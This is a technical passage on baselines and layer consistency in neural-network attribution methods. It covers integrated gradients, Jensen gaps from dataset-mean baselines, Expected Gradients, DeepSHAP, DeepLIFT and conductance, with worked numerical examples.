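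Folding also saves computation. If a ReLU layer has no separate biases, doubling its input doubles its output, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero. Bushnaq and colleagues could therefore skip the integral and multiply each activation by the gradient at its actual value. They did the same for GELU and report that the approximation is good. This is true for large positive inputs, but for a weighted input of 1 the shortcut gives 1.083, while GELU outputs 0.841, and for −1 it gives 0.083, while GELU outputs −0.159. The shortcut can therefore produce attributions that don't add up, even in a layer with a gap of zero.

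### Networks without biases

A more drastic option is to build networks without biases. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained three image classifiers both with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured how often the correct label was among each network's five highest-scoring labels.

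| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The loss is between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. In the networks without biases, integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input, which takes one gradient calculation. The two differed by 79% to 98% on average in the networks with biases, and by 1.2% at most in those without. Hesse and colleagues also prove more generally that if multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, integrated gradients from zero is gradient times input divided by k. For x_1 · x_2 at (2, 3), k is 2 and gradient times input is 6 for each input, so each attribution is 3, as found earlier.

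Removing the biases also makes a classifier insensitive to contrast, because halving every pixel value halves every score and leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged. The accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet, which has biases, dropped sharply at low contrast. However, a network without biases must output zero for a zero input. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit every task and recommend testing whether it does before adopting their method. Removing the biases also doesn't help explain a network that already has them, since deleting them after training would change what the network computes.

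### Recentring the sigmoid

Folding or removing biases does not help with a sigmoid. Both make the weighted input zero at the baseline, but a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. The sigmoid itself introduces this offset, so the correction has to come after the activation function.

We can replace the sigmoid with sigmoid(z) − 0.5, which is 0 at z = 0, without changing the network's outputs. The next layer then receives activations that are 0.5 lower, so we add 0.5 times the sum of each receiving unit's incoming weights to its bias. The new function equals ½ tanh(z/2), so every sigmoid network can be rewritten as a tanh network. The same change works for softplus, with 0.693 in place of 0.5.

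In the running example, h = sigmoid(z) and y = sigmoid(2h), with z = 2, h = 0.881 and y = 0.853. Recentring changes the hidden activation to 0.381, and integrated gradients now attributes all of it to z, which closes the first gap. The output becomes y = sigmoid(2 × 0.381 + 1), where the 1 is a new bias that moves the offset into the next layer. The user again has to decide whether to leave the bias on.

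If the bias stays on, y is sigmoid(1) = 0.731 at the baseline, and the hidden unit receives only the remaining 0.122. If the user treats the bias as an input and sets it to zero at the baseline too, y starts at 0.5, which leaves 0.353 to divide. The hidden unit contributes 0.762 to the weighted input and the bias contributes 1, so they receive 0.153 and 0.201.

| Version of the network | Hidden unit's share of y | Bias's share | Value of y at the baseline |
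|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.353 | none | 0.5 |
| Recentred, new bias on | 0.122 | 0 | 0.731 |
| Recentred, new bias folded | 0.153 | 0.201 | 0.5 |

Each row sums to 0.853, apart from rounding. The 0.5 in the last row is the output unit's own offset, which the user can remove by recentring y as well. With the new bias on, recentring y would still leave a gap of 0.231. Recentring therefore gives consistency with zero baselines only when combined with folding.

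The 0.201 is the same credit that remained unassigned when credit for y passed back from h to z in the original network. Recentring and folding assign it to a bias, so all the credit is assigned, but that bias did not exist until the user rewrote the network.

The hidden unit's share of y can fall by more than half even though the network computes the same outputs. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a given function of given inputs, and recentring changes the hidden activation, which is the input to the second step. Leaving the new bias on has the same effect as keeping the original network and moving the baseline of h from 0 to 0.5.

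### The offset as a term of its own

A user can keep the network's offsets as separate terms in the explanation instead of rewriting the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) do this for whole networks in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They prove that the output of a ReLU network equals the sum of each input times its gradient plus the sum of each bias times its gradient, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline. They argue that a map of input attributions alone can't account for a network's output, since even a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters.

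For other activation functions, they draw the tangent at the actual weighted input z and call its height at zero the implicit bias. For a sigmoid at z = 2, the slope is 0.105, so the tangent accounts for 0.210 of the output and the implicit bias for the other 0.671. Integrated gradients from zero gives 0.381 and 0.5. Unlike the consistency gap, the implicit bias depends on the input (at z = 0 it is 0.5, and at z = 5 it is 0.960). In the running example, the full-gradient decomposition divides y as follows:

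| Method | Input z | Hidden unit's offset | Output unit's offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, recentred and folded | 0.153 | 0.201 | 0.5 |
| Full-gradient decomposition | 0.053 | 0.168 | 0.633 |

Both rows account for all of y, but the second attributes a third as much to the input, because an implicit bias reflects both the function's value at 0 and how much it bends between 0 and z. Even tanh, which is 0 at 0, has an implicit bias. At z = 2 it outputs 0.964, and the tangent accounts for only 0.141 of that. The constant gap is therefore the better choice for a user who wants to correct for f(0) alone.

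ReLU has no implicit bias, so once the user includes all the explicit biases as inputs to a ReLU network, integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times value for every input and every bias. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend that researchers state which quantity an attribution method divides up. With the biases included, integrated gradients divides the whole output F(x), whereas with the biases left on in the baseline it divides only F(x) − F(0).

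The agreement brings back the saturation problem. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Sundararajan and colleagues used to show that gradients can miss an input's effect, has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 2, Srinivas and Fleuret assign the whole output of 1 to the outer bias and nothing to x. They defend this result on the grounds that it doesn't depend on a baseline. Integrated gradients with both biases folded in gives the same answer, because along the line from zero the function is α − ReLU(α − 2α) = α, and only the outer bias contributes to it.

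But x alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so an explanation that gives it no credit misses what most users want to know. To give x the credit, a user has to leave both biases on at the baseline. The hidden unit ReLU(1 − x) then outputs 1 when x is 0, so its baseline has to be 1, not 0, for the attributions to add up.

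## Why does the dataset mean fail, and does averaging over data points repair it?

The other common baseline is the dataset mean, which is each unit's average activation over all the examples in a dataset. Attributions then explain why an activation is above or below its usual level, and an upstream unit at its own usual level receives no credit.

The mean also avoids some arbitrary choices that come with zero. Adding a constant to an activation and compensating in the next layer's bias changes attributions measured from zero, but not those measured from the mean, because the mean shifts by the same amount. The user also doesn't have to decide how to treat a folded bias, because the constant activation has a mean of 1, so the baseline leaves the bias on.

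A layer's mean output usually differs from its output at the mean input, so the attributions don't add up to what they are supposed to explain, the difference between the layer's output and its mean output.

### The Jensen gap

Let E stand for the average over the dataset. The baselines of two successive layers are b = E[a] and b′ = E[F(a)], so the consistency gap F(b) − b′ is

F(E[a]) − E[F(a)]

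Mathematicians call this difference a Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality of 1906. By that inequality, if a function curves upwards, its value at the mean is never greater than the mean of its values.

In a typical layer, F(a) = f(Wa + c), only the activation function f causes a gap, because the weighted input Wa + c at the mean activations equals the mean weighted input. If z is a unit's weighted input, the unit's gap is f(E[z]) − E[f(z)].

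Suppose a dataset has two examples, and a ReLU unit's weighted inputs for them are −2 and 2. The mean weighted input is 0, where ReLU outputs 0. The unit's actual outputs are 0 and 2, which average 1, so the gap (the output at the mean input minus the mean output) is −1. For a sigmoid unit with weighted inputs 0 and 4, the output at the mean input is sigmoid(2) = 0.881. The actual outputs are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741, so the gap is 0.140.

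| Unit | Weighted input | Output | Output minus mean output | Sum of attributions from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0.500 | −0.241 | −0.381 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 0.982 | 0.241 | 0.101 |

For the example at −2, the attributions don't explain at all why the ReLU unit is below its usual level. For the example at 2, they are twice as large as they should be.

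Without a bias, ReLU has no gap with a zero baseline, so a function that passes the test for zero can fail the test for the mean. The reverse can also happen. If the sigmoid unit's weighted inputs were −2 and 2, its outputs would be 0.119 and 0.881. These average 0.5, which is also its output at the mean input, so there would be no gap with the mean baseline.

Like any constant gap, the Jensen gap still distorts credit passed back through several layers. The units before the sigmoid receive 42% of its credit (0.101 out of 0.241) when its weighted input is 4, and 158% when the weighted input is 0.

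### How large the gap is

For a smooth activation function, a second-order approximation gives the size of the gap. Let μ be the mean of the weighted input and σ² its variance. Near μ,

f(z) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(z − μ) + ½ f″(μ)(z − μ)²

Averaging over the dataset removes the middle term, because z − μ averages to zero, and turns (z − μ)² into σ². Therefore E[f(z)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ)σ², and

gap ≈ −½ f″(μ)σ²

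The gap grows with the spread of the data and with the curvature of the function. For a sigmoid at μ = 2, the second derivative is −0.080. The table compares the estimate with the true gap for three pairs of weighted inputs, each with a mean of 2.

| Weighted inputs | Variance | Mean output | True gap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.842 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 0.741 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
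| −3 and 7 | 25 | 0.523 | 0.358 | 1.000 |

The estimate is good when the spread is small and useless when it is large. In the last row, it equals the sigmoid's entire range.

The estimate doesn't work for ReLU, which has no curvature except at its kink. If ReLU's weighted inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the gap is about −0.4σ. It shrinks to −0.083σ when the mean is one standard deviation from 0, and to −0.008σ when it is two. Relative to the spread, the gap is therefore largest in units that are active for about half of the examples.

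The gap is zero for every possible dataset only if the layer is linear, apart from its biases. On a particular dataset, a nonlinear unit can still have zero gap if its weighted input never varies, or if errors on either side of the mean cancel, as they do for a sigmoid with inputs of −2 and 2. ReLU bends only upwards, so its errors can't cancel, and a ReLU unit has zero gap only if its weighted input never changes sign across the dataset.

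### Layers without biases

A model without biases can still have a Jensen gap. Every layer of Meta's Llama models maps zero to zero, but the gated units and normalisation steps are nonlinear, so the mean input to a layer generally doesn't map to its mean output.

A gated unit multiplies a weighted sum by a gate. The mean of this product is the product of the two means plus the covariance, which measures how much the weighted sum and the gate rise and fall together. The gap of the multiplication is therefore minus the covariance. Suppose the weighted sum and the gate are 1 and 0 for one example, and 3 and 2 for another. The products are 0 and 6, which average 3. The means are 2 and 1, and their product is 2, so the gap is 2 − 3 = −1.

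RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Without the learned weights, it turns (2, 0) into (1.414, 0) and (0, 2) into (0, 1.414), and the mean of these outputs is (0.707, 0.707). The mean of the inputs is (1, 1), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged, so normalising the mean gives entries 0.293 larger than averaging the normalised vectors. The results differ because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, and normalising after averaging rescales the shortened mean to full length.

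### A state the data never takes

The mean may also be a point that the network never produces in normal use, in which case training doesn't constrain how the next layer responds to it. For example, if exactly one of ten units is active for each image of a digit, and each is active equally often, the mean has all ten units at 0.1.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises this objection about the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection and a standard example of chaos. The system's state consists of three numbers, x, y and z, and its trajectory moves irregularly between two lobes. The study trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and the network explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data. The study then used the mean state as the baseline for integrated gradients, but cautioned that the mean "may not be a realisable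 state".

For this system, the equations settle the matter:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Flipping the signs of x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so over a long run both average 0, while z averages about 23.5 in simulations. If x and y are both 0, they stay 0 and z falls steadily to 0. A trajectory that passed through the mean state would never return to the lobes. The chaotic trajectory keeps returning to them, so it can't pass through the mean.

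The equations also give the size of the Jensen gap. Starting from the mean state, z drops from 23.5 to 12.1 in 0.25 time units. But z averaged over the whole trajectory stays at 23.5 at any time, so the average correct forecast is also 23.5. The gap for z is therefore 12.1 − 23.5 = −11.4. If the network matches the equations at the mean state, a forecast equal to the average, z = 23.5, has attributions that sum to 11.4.

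The study describes attributions from the mean state as explaining "departures from the mean prediction". In a nonlinear model, they instead explain departures from the prediction at the mean state. The mean prediction and the prediction at the mean state are the same for x and y by symmetry, but for z they differ by almost half of z's average value.

Unlike the dataset mean, the all-zero state is a consistent baseline. It is an equilibrium of the equations, so the forecast from zero is zero and there is no gap. The study still rejects it as unrealistic because the system never visits it.

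To check its attributions, the study replaced the network's gradients with exact derivatives of the Lorenz equations and applied the same formulas. For all but one method, the sizes of the network's attributions correlated with those of the physical version at 0.86 or more. This is evidence that the network had learned much of the physics, but it doesn't support choosing the mean as the baseline, because the physical version of integrated gradients needs a baseline too.

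The study suggests other reference states for weather models, such as the average for the same day of the year, a reference forecast, or another forecast in the same ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points). A single forecast is at least a state the model produced, which may not be true of an average.

### Averaging the attributions instead of the activations

The Jensen gap arises from averaging the activations before applying the layer map. This can be fixed by calculating attributions with each data point as the baseline and then averaging them.

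Let b^s be a layer's activations for data point s. The network computes the next layer's activations for s as F(b^s), so if both layers use their activations for s as baselines, layer consistency holds for every s.

Let A_ij^s be the attribution of unit i to upstream unit j, measured from b^s. By completeness,

A_i1^s + A_i2^s + … + A_in^s = F_i(a) − F_i(b^s)

Here F_i(a) is the activation to be explained, a′_i, and F_i(b^s) is the same unit's activation for data point s. Averaging both sides over the dataset gives

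Ā_i1 + Ā_i2 + … + Ā_in = a′_i − E[a′_i]

where Ā_ij is the average attribution. The averages add up to the unit's departure from its dataset mean. Nothing in the argument depends on the layer or its activation function, so it holds at every layer and for sigmoids, biases, attention and normalisation alike.

In the sigmoid example, the point at 4 has two baselines, 0 and 4. Its attribution is 0.982 − 0.5 = 0.482 from the first and 0 from the second. The average is 0.241, which matches the output's departure from its mean, whereas the single mean baseline gave 0.101. For the ReLU unit, the attributions become −1 and 1, which also match the departures.

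Averaging also changes how the total is divided. For the gated unit with a weighted sum of 3 and a gate of 2, the product is 6, which is 3 above its mean:

| Baseline | Attribution to weighted sum | Attribution to gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Data point (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Data point (3, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the two data points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Averaging over data points gives each factor 0.5 less than the mean baseline does. For a product, averaging always splits the Jensen gap equally between the two factors. A linear layer has no Jensen gap, so the two methods give identical attributions.

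Each line now starts and ends at activations that the network produces, but it can still pass through unrealistic points. In the ten-unit example, the midpoint between two digits has two units at 0.5. The Lorenz study notes that a straight line between two realistic physical states can likewise cross regions without physical meaning.

Attributions can also cancel when they are averaged over a dataset. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the line between them and changes the sign of every attribution. If every data point serves as both an input and a baseline, each connection's average attribution is therefore exactly zero, however strong the connection is. A graph of connection strengths has to use absolute values or squares instead. Apollo Research used the root mean square for a related reason, to stop positive and negative attributions from cancelling.

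### Expected Gradients and the cost of sampling

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced this average for the inputs of a whole network in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* and called it Expected Gradients. They presented it as a way to avoid an arbitrary baseline, since it represents an unknown input with the values that input takes in the data. They also noted that the attributions sum to the output minus its average over the baselines. The same formula works between hidden layers, but every layer has to use the same data points.

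With 1,000 data points as baselines and 50 steps per line, integrating separately from every baseline takes 50,000 gradient calculations for a single explanation. Erion and colleagues instead combine the average over baselines and the average along each line into one. They draw a random data point b as the baseline and a random α between 0 and 1, calculate the gradient at b + α(a − b), and multiply it by a − b, entry by entry. They repeat this and average the results to estimate the attributions.

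They used attributions during training, for example to penalise an image classifier when neighbouring pixels received very different attributions, so they needed an estimate that took little compute. One draw per training example at each step was enough because training averages over many steps, and this added only one gradient calculation per step. To display attributions for individual images, they used 100 draws.

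The sampling error in a single explanation can be substantial because it isn't averaged over training steps. In the sigmoid example with a weighted input of 4, half of the draws use the baseline 4 and give 0. The other half use the baseline 0 and give between 0.07 and 1, depending on α. The average is the correct 0.241, but the standard deviation of a draw is 0.329. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.033, or 14% of the attribution, and reducing it to 5% takes about 750 draws.

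These errors also mean that the estimated attributions no longer add up exactly. To keep the layers consistent, a user can instead use the same sample of data points at every layer and integrate along each line separately. Apart from numerical error in the integrals, the attributions then add up to the activation minus its mean over the sample. With 100 data points, the sample mean of the sigmoid unit has a standard error of 0.024. This error changes the level that the activation is compared with, but it doesn't make the totals differ between layers. Choosing a new sample for each layer would, because the samples would have different means.

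Averaging over a small fixed sample of data points is practical with DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass per baseline. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, for instance, averages DeepLIFT attributions over 50 random data points.

In a language model, each baseline has to be a whole text, because the attention output for one token depends on the other tokens. If each token's baseline came from a different text, the attention output for that mixture would not match the activations recorded for any of the texts.

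### Passing credit through a series of models

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, arrived at the same procedure while trying to explain predictions that pass through several models, such as a bank's loan model that uses a credit score from another company's model. Their method, DeepSHAP, extends DeepLIFT's way of passing attributions backwards to chains that can include neural networks, decision trees and linear models.

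An earlier version of DeepSHAP used the average input as its only baseline. Chen and colleagues call this incorrect for nonlinear models because it doesn't give the Shapley values they want to approximate. A Shapley value averages over all the orders of switching inputs on. In their definition, inputs that are still off take values drawn from the data, independently of the inputs already on, and the output for each combination is averaged over these draws. Because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of these outputs, it equals the average of the Shapley values calculated using each data point as the baseline.

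This argument depends on how we define an absent input. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative that averages only over data consistent with the inputs that are present, and note that the two definitions agree only if the inputs are independent. The argument from layer consistency requires only completeness and baselines that are images of one another, so it doesn't depend on either definition.

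Chen and colleagues prove that, for a single baseline, the credits at each stage add up to the final output for the input minus the final output for the baseline. As in DeepLIFT, each model's baseline is the previous model's output for the original baseline, so the change in output that the credit is divided by at each model cancels. If an intermediate output doesn't change, the divisor is zero, but that output also gets zero credit under integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or Shapley values, so there is none to pass back.

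They trace each baseline through the whole series and average only at the end. The order matters because averaging at each layer can require dividing by zero. Suppose a hidden unit h takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in the data and the output is h². For the data point with h = 0, the output is 0, which is ⅔ below its mean, so h receives an average credit of −⅔. To pass that credit on, a user who averaged at each layer would have to divide it by the difference between h and its mean, which is 0. When the baselines are traced separately, −1 and 1 each give a credit of −1 and a nonzero change in h, so the division works.

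Correct totals don't guarantee a correct division among the inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge in the 2022 published version of *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* that their method is a biased approximation of the Shapley values for the whole series. They accept this bias in exchange for speed. The method is exact if all the models are linear, but they warn that it may violate implementation invariance.

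One experiment tested the method on home equity loan applications, simulating a bank that uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. Each company can explain its own model and pass on the attributions without revealing the model, but all three need the same baselines, which in the experiment were 100 randomly chosen applicants. If each company used its own average instead, the Jensen gaps would reappear between companies, because the fraud score of the average applicant generally differs from the average fraud score.

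To test the attributions, they replaced the five most important of each applicant's 22 features with baseline values and measured the change in the prediction. The method did about as well as the best method that requires access to all three models, and ran much faster.

Another experiment, on an image classifier, compared a single black baseline with averaging attributions over 1,000 training images used as baselines. The black baseline gave dark pixels little credit even where the object was black, while averaging gave them much more. This partly follows from the formula, which gives no credit to a pixel that equals its baseline. The experiment didn't include the mean image, so it isn't evidence about the Jensen gap.

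Averaging still requires choosing which data points to use, because the proof of consistency works for any set of them. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of this choice with a network that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years. For a 74-year-old man compared with the general population, age and sex were among the most important inputs. When they compared him only with older men, sex had no effect, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered more.

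One recommendation is to group people by characteristics that can't be changed, such as age and sex, and use the group closest to the person whose prediction is being explained as the set of baselines. In a test on older men, baselines chosen this way identified important features better than baselines from the general population. But the test removed features by setting them to the average for older men, so it measured importance relative to the same group that supplied the baselines.

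## Can one reference input set the baseline for every layer?

Zero and the dataset mean leave gaps because the user chooses a baseline for each layer separately. Averaging over data points closes the gaps, but every explanation then needs many baselines. A fix that takes less computation is to run one reference input x′, such as a black image, through the network and use the activation vector it produces at each layer as that layer's baseline. This vector is called the layer's propagated baseline.

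To see that this closes every gap, number the layers from 0 at the input, and let F_l be the layer map from layer l to layer l + 1. The propagated baselines are b_0 = x′ and

b_(l+1) = F_l(b_l)

The consistency gap at layer l + 1, F_l(b_l) − b_(l+1), is zero by this definition. The proof uses no property of the layer maps, so it holds for networks with sigmoids, biases, attention and normalisation.

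In the running example, h = sigmoid(z) and y = sigmoid(2h), and the input is z = 2. With the reference input z = 0, the baselines are sigmoid(0) = 0.5 for h and sigmoid(2 × 0.5) = 0.731 for y.

| Unit | Baseline | Activation | Activation minus baseline | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| y | 0.731 | 0.853 | 0.122 | 0.122 |

The attribution of h to z now accounts for the whole difference between h and its baseline, so z receives all 0.122 of the credit that h received for y. With zero baselines, z received only 43% of h's credit.

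The drawback is that the attributions explain less of the output. The network outputs 0.853 for this input and 0.731 for the reference input, so the attributions explain only the difference of 0.122. Recentring the sigmoid and leaving the new bias on divides the output in the same way.

A user who wants a comparison with the average can use the mean input as the reference input. The baselines for the hidden layers are then the activations at the mean input, not the mean activations.

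### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT's reference activations are propagated baselines, so it only needs a rule for dividing each unit's difference from its reference among the units before it. Write Δ for the difference between a quantity's actual value and its reference value. For a unit with weighted input z and output f(z), the contribution of upstream unit k, which has weight w_k and activation a_k, is

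C_k = w_k × Δa_k × Δf(z) / Δz

The last factor comes from Shrikumar and colleagues' Rescale rule. The terms w_k × Δa_k add up to Δz, so the contributions add up to Δf(z). If Δz is close to zero, they use the gradient instead of the ratio to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

For an ordinary layer, this is exactly integrated gradients. As the activations move in a straight line from b to a, the weighted input z also moves in a straight line from its reference value to its actual value. The average slope of f along that line is therefore Δf(z) / Δz, so no numerical integration is needed.

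To explain an output several layers away, DeepLIFT divides each contribution by the upstream unit's difference from its reference, which gives a multiplier that acts as an average slope. To get the multiplier from an input to the output, it multiplies the multiplier into each hidden unit by the multiplier out of that unit, then adds up the products. In the running example, the two multipliers are 0.381 / 2 = 0.190 and 0.122 / 0.381 = 0.321. Their product is 0.061, and multiplying by the change of 2 in z gives 0.122 again. In every layer, the contributions add up to the output minus its value for the reference input.

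DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule therefore gives the same result as applying integrated gradients to one ordinary layer at a time, using baselines propagated from the reference input, and passing the credit back.

Biases receive no credit in this scheme because they are also present for the reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU unit with a bias of −10. For an input of 10.1, the unit outputs 0.1, and gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. For an input of 9.9, it assigns 0 to both. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to the input of 10.1 and 0 to the input of 9.9, so a small change in the input no longer causes a jump in the attributions.

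### Layer integrated gradients

A user who only wants to know how a hidden layer affects the network's output can skip the layers in between. Let y(x) be the network's output for input x, and let G be the part of the network after the chosen layer, so y(x) = G(a). Layer integrated gradients gives hidden unit j the attribution

(a_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂a_j (b + α(a − b)) dα

In Captum, a library of attribution methods for the machine learning framework PyTorch, the code runs the input and the reference input forward to the chosen layer and records a and b. It then follows the straight line between them, by default in 50 steps. If the user doesn't supply a reference input, the code uses zeros at the network's input, not in the hidden layer. For a language model that receives text as a list of token numbers, the default reference input is therefore a text made up entirely of token number 0, whatever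 that token is.

The attributions add up to G(a) − G(b), which equals y(x) − y(x′) if everything that affects the output passes through the chosen layer. Captum checks the numerical integration by comparing the sum with y(x) − y(x′), so the check depends on this condition.

Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer, can make that layer's attributions fail to sum to the change in output. Suppose a network computes h = 2x and outputs y = h + x, so x also reaches the output without passing through h. For x = 1 and a reference input of 0, the output rises from 0 to 3. Captum runs the network on the actual input and replaces only the chosen layer's activations, so the x that bypasses h stays at 1 throughout the integration. The attribution to h is therefore 2, but the check compares it with 3, and using more integration steps can't remove the difference.

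Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this in DeepLIFT by dividing a target's difference from its reference value among units that are together necessary and sufficient to compute the target. In a transformer, each attention and MLP step adds its output to the token's vector, which a skip connection carries past the step. Later layers therefore can't be computed from an MLP's output alone, but they can be computed from the sum of the two vectors at every token.

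### Conductance

Conductance keeps its straight line at the network's input instead. Let h_j(α) be the activation of hidden unit j when the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The conductance of unit j is

∫₀¹ ∂G/∂h_j × dh_j/dα dα

Both factors are evaluated at the same point on the path, so a unit that changes only where the output doesn't respond to it has zero conductance.

To compute it, Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on a series of inputs along the line. At each input, they multiply the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous input, then add up the products. Dhamdhere and colleagues had used a slower implementation, which forced them to limit one of their tests to 100 images. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later used the faster form, under the name Neuron Integrated Gradients, to find important units in a model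 that ranks search results.

The conductances in each hidden layer not only add up to y(x) − y(x′) but also agree in detail with the attributions to the inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues write out the share of input i's attribution that flows through hidden unit j:

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂h_j × ∂h_j/∂x_i dα

These shares form a table with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit in the layer. Row i sums to the integrated gradients attribution of input i, and column j sums to the conductance of unit j.

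Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether conductance finds useful units in an image classifier. For four sets of five image labels, they trained small classifiers on a few filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. The classifiers averaged 69% accuracy with the five filters of highest conductance, 57% with filters chosen by gradient times activation, and 47% with filters chosen by activation alone. They didn't test a straight-line path through the hidden layer, so the results don't show which path is better.

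### Equal totals, different shares

DeepLIFT, layer integrated gradients and conductance can disagree even when they start from the same reference input and have no consistency gap. A straight line between two inputs generally becomes a curve in the next layer, while a method that interpolates directly in that layer follows a straight line between the same two endpoints. By completeness, the attributions add up to the same total on either path, but how that total is divided among the layer's units depends on the path.

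Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1)

h_2 = ReLU(x_2 − 1)

y = ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − 1)

For the input (2, 2), the hidden activations are (2, 1) and the output is 2. For the reference input (0, 0), the hidden activations and the output are all 0.

Along the straight line at the input, both inputs equal 2α. The hidden unit h_1 rises steadily, but h_2 stays at 0 until the halfway point, where the output also starts to rise. In the second half, h_1 goes from 1 to 2 and h_2 goes from 0 to 1, so each has a conductance of 1.

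Along the straight line in the hidden layer, the activations are (2α, α), and the output starts to rise after only a third of the way. Over the remaining two thirds, h_1 rises by 1.333 and h_2 by 0.667. Each hidden unit depends on only one input, so passing the credit back gives x_1 and x_2 those same amounts.

| Path | h_1 | h_2 | x_1 | x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line at the input (integrated gradients, conductance) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
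| A new line in each layer (DeepLIFT, layer integrated gradients passed back) | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 2 |

The two paths differ at their midpoints. The input halfway along the line, (1, 1), produces the hidden activations (1, 0), while the midpoint of the hidden line is (1, 0.5). In this network, another input, such as (1, 1.5), would produce that midpoint. But if both hidden units read the same input x, with h_1 = ReLU(x) and h_2 = ReLU(x − 1), no input produces it. Integrating along a straight line through a hidden layer can therefore include gradients at activations the network never has. Conductance uses only activations that some input produces, though that input may be unnatural, such as a photograph faded almost to black.

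Conductance also has a drawback, because hidden activations can reverse direction along the path. For example, a network might have one input x, which goes from 0 to 2. In its second hidden layer, unit p = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1)) rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2, and unit q equals x. The output is ReLU(p + q − 1), which is 0 at the reference input x = 0 and 1 at x = 2.

The output starts to change at x = 0.5, when p and q are both 0.5. From there to the end of the path, p falls by 0.5 and q rises by 1.5, so their conductances are −0.5 and 1.5. The conductance of p is negative even though its activation is the same for the input and the reference input. Along the straight line in that layer, p stays at 0 and has an attribution of 0, while q has an attribution of 1.

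Which result is better depends on the question. Someone asking which activations differ from the reference, and how much each difference matters, won't want to attribute anything to p. But the −0.5 is needed if the hidden units' attributions should agree with the attributions to the network's inputs.

The axioms for integrated gradients don't settle this. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that each of four sets of axioms is satisfied only by integrated gradients. But such results take a function and its inputs as given, so they favour a straight line at the network's input if the function is the whole network, and a straight line in the hidden layer if the function is G.

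In practice the difference can be small. Shrikumar and colleagues compared conductance with DeepLIFT in 2018 on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using a black image as the reference input. In each of two layers they took the 10% of units furthest from their reference activations, set them back to those activations, and measured the change in the output. They compared this change with the sum of the units' contributions. The mean absolute errors were:

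| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Conductance and the Rescale rule differed by less than 1%. But a single gradient did equally well, which suggests that the response to these units was nearly linear along the path. In a linear network all paths give the same answer, so this was a weak test for distinguishing them.

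In this experiment, the rule for dividing credit mattered more than the path. DeepLIFT's default settings did better with the same reference activations. In the fully connected layers, they use a different rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. For min(x_1, x_2), RevealCancel splits the credit equally, as Shapley–Shubik does.

DeepLIFT was also faster, taking about 15 seconds compared with 564 seconds for conductance with 10 steps. However, Shrikumar and colleagues note that better batching would speed up conductance.

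### When units multiply

DeepLIFT's totals can be wrong even though its references are consistent. Ancona and colleagues show this with the function ReLU(x_1 − 1) × ReLU(x_2). Both factors are 0 at the reference input (0, 0), and they are 1 and 3 at the input (2, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 3.

The Rescale rule covers functions of a single number, such as ReLU, but not products. In the formulation that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the multiplication keeps its ordinary gradient at the actual input, so each factor's change is multiplied by the full value of the other factor. This gives 1 × 3 = 3 for x_1 and 3 × 1 = 3 for x_2. The sum is 6, twice the change in the output.

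| Method | x_1 | x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients at the input | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
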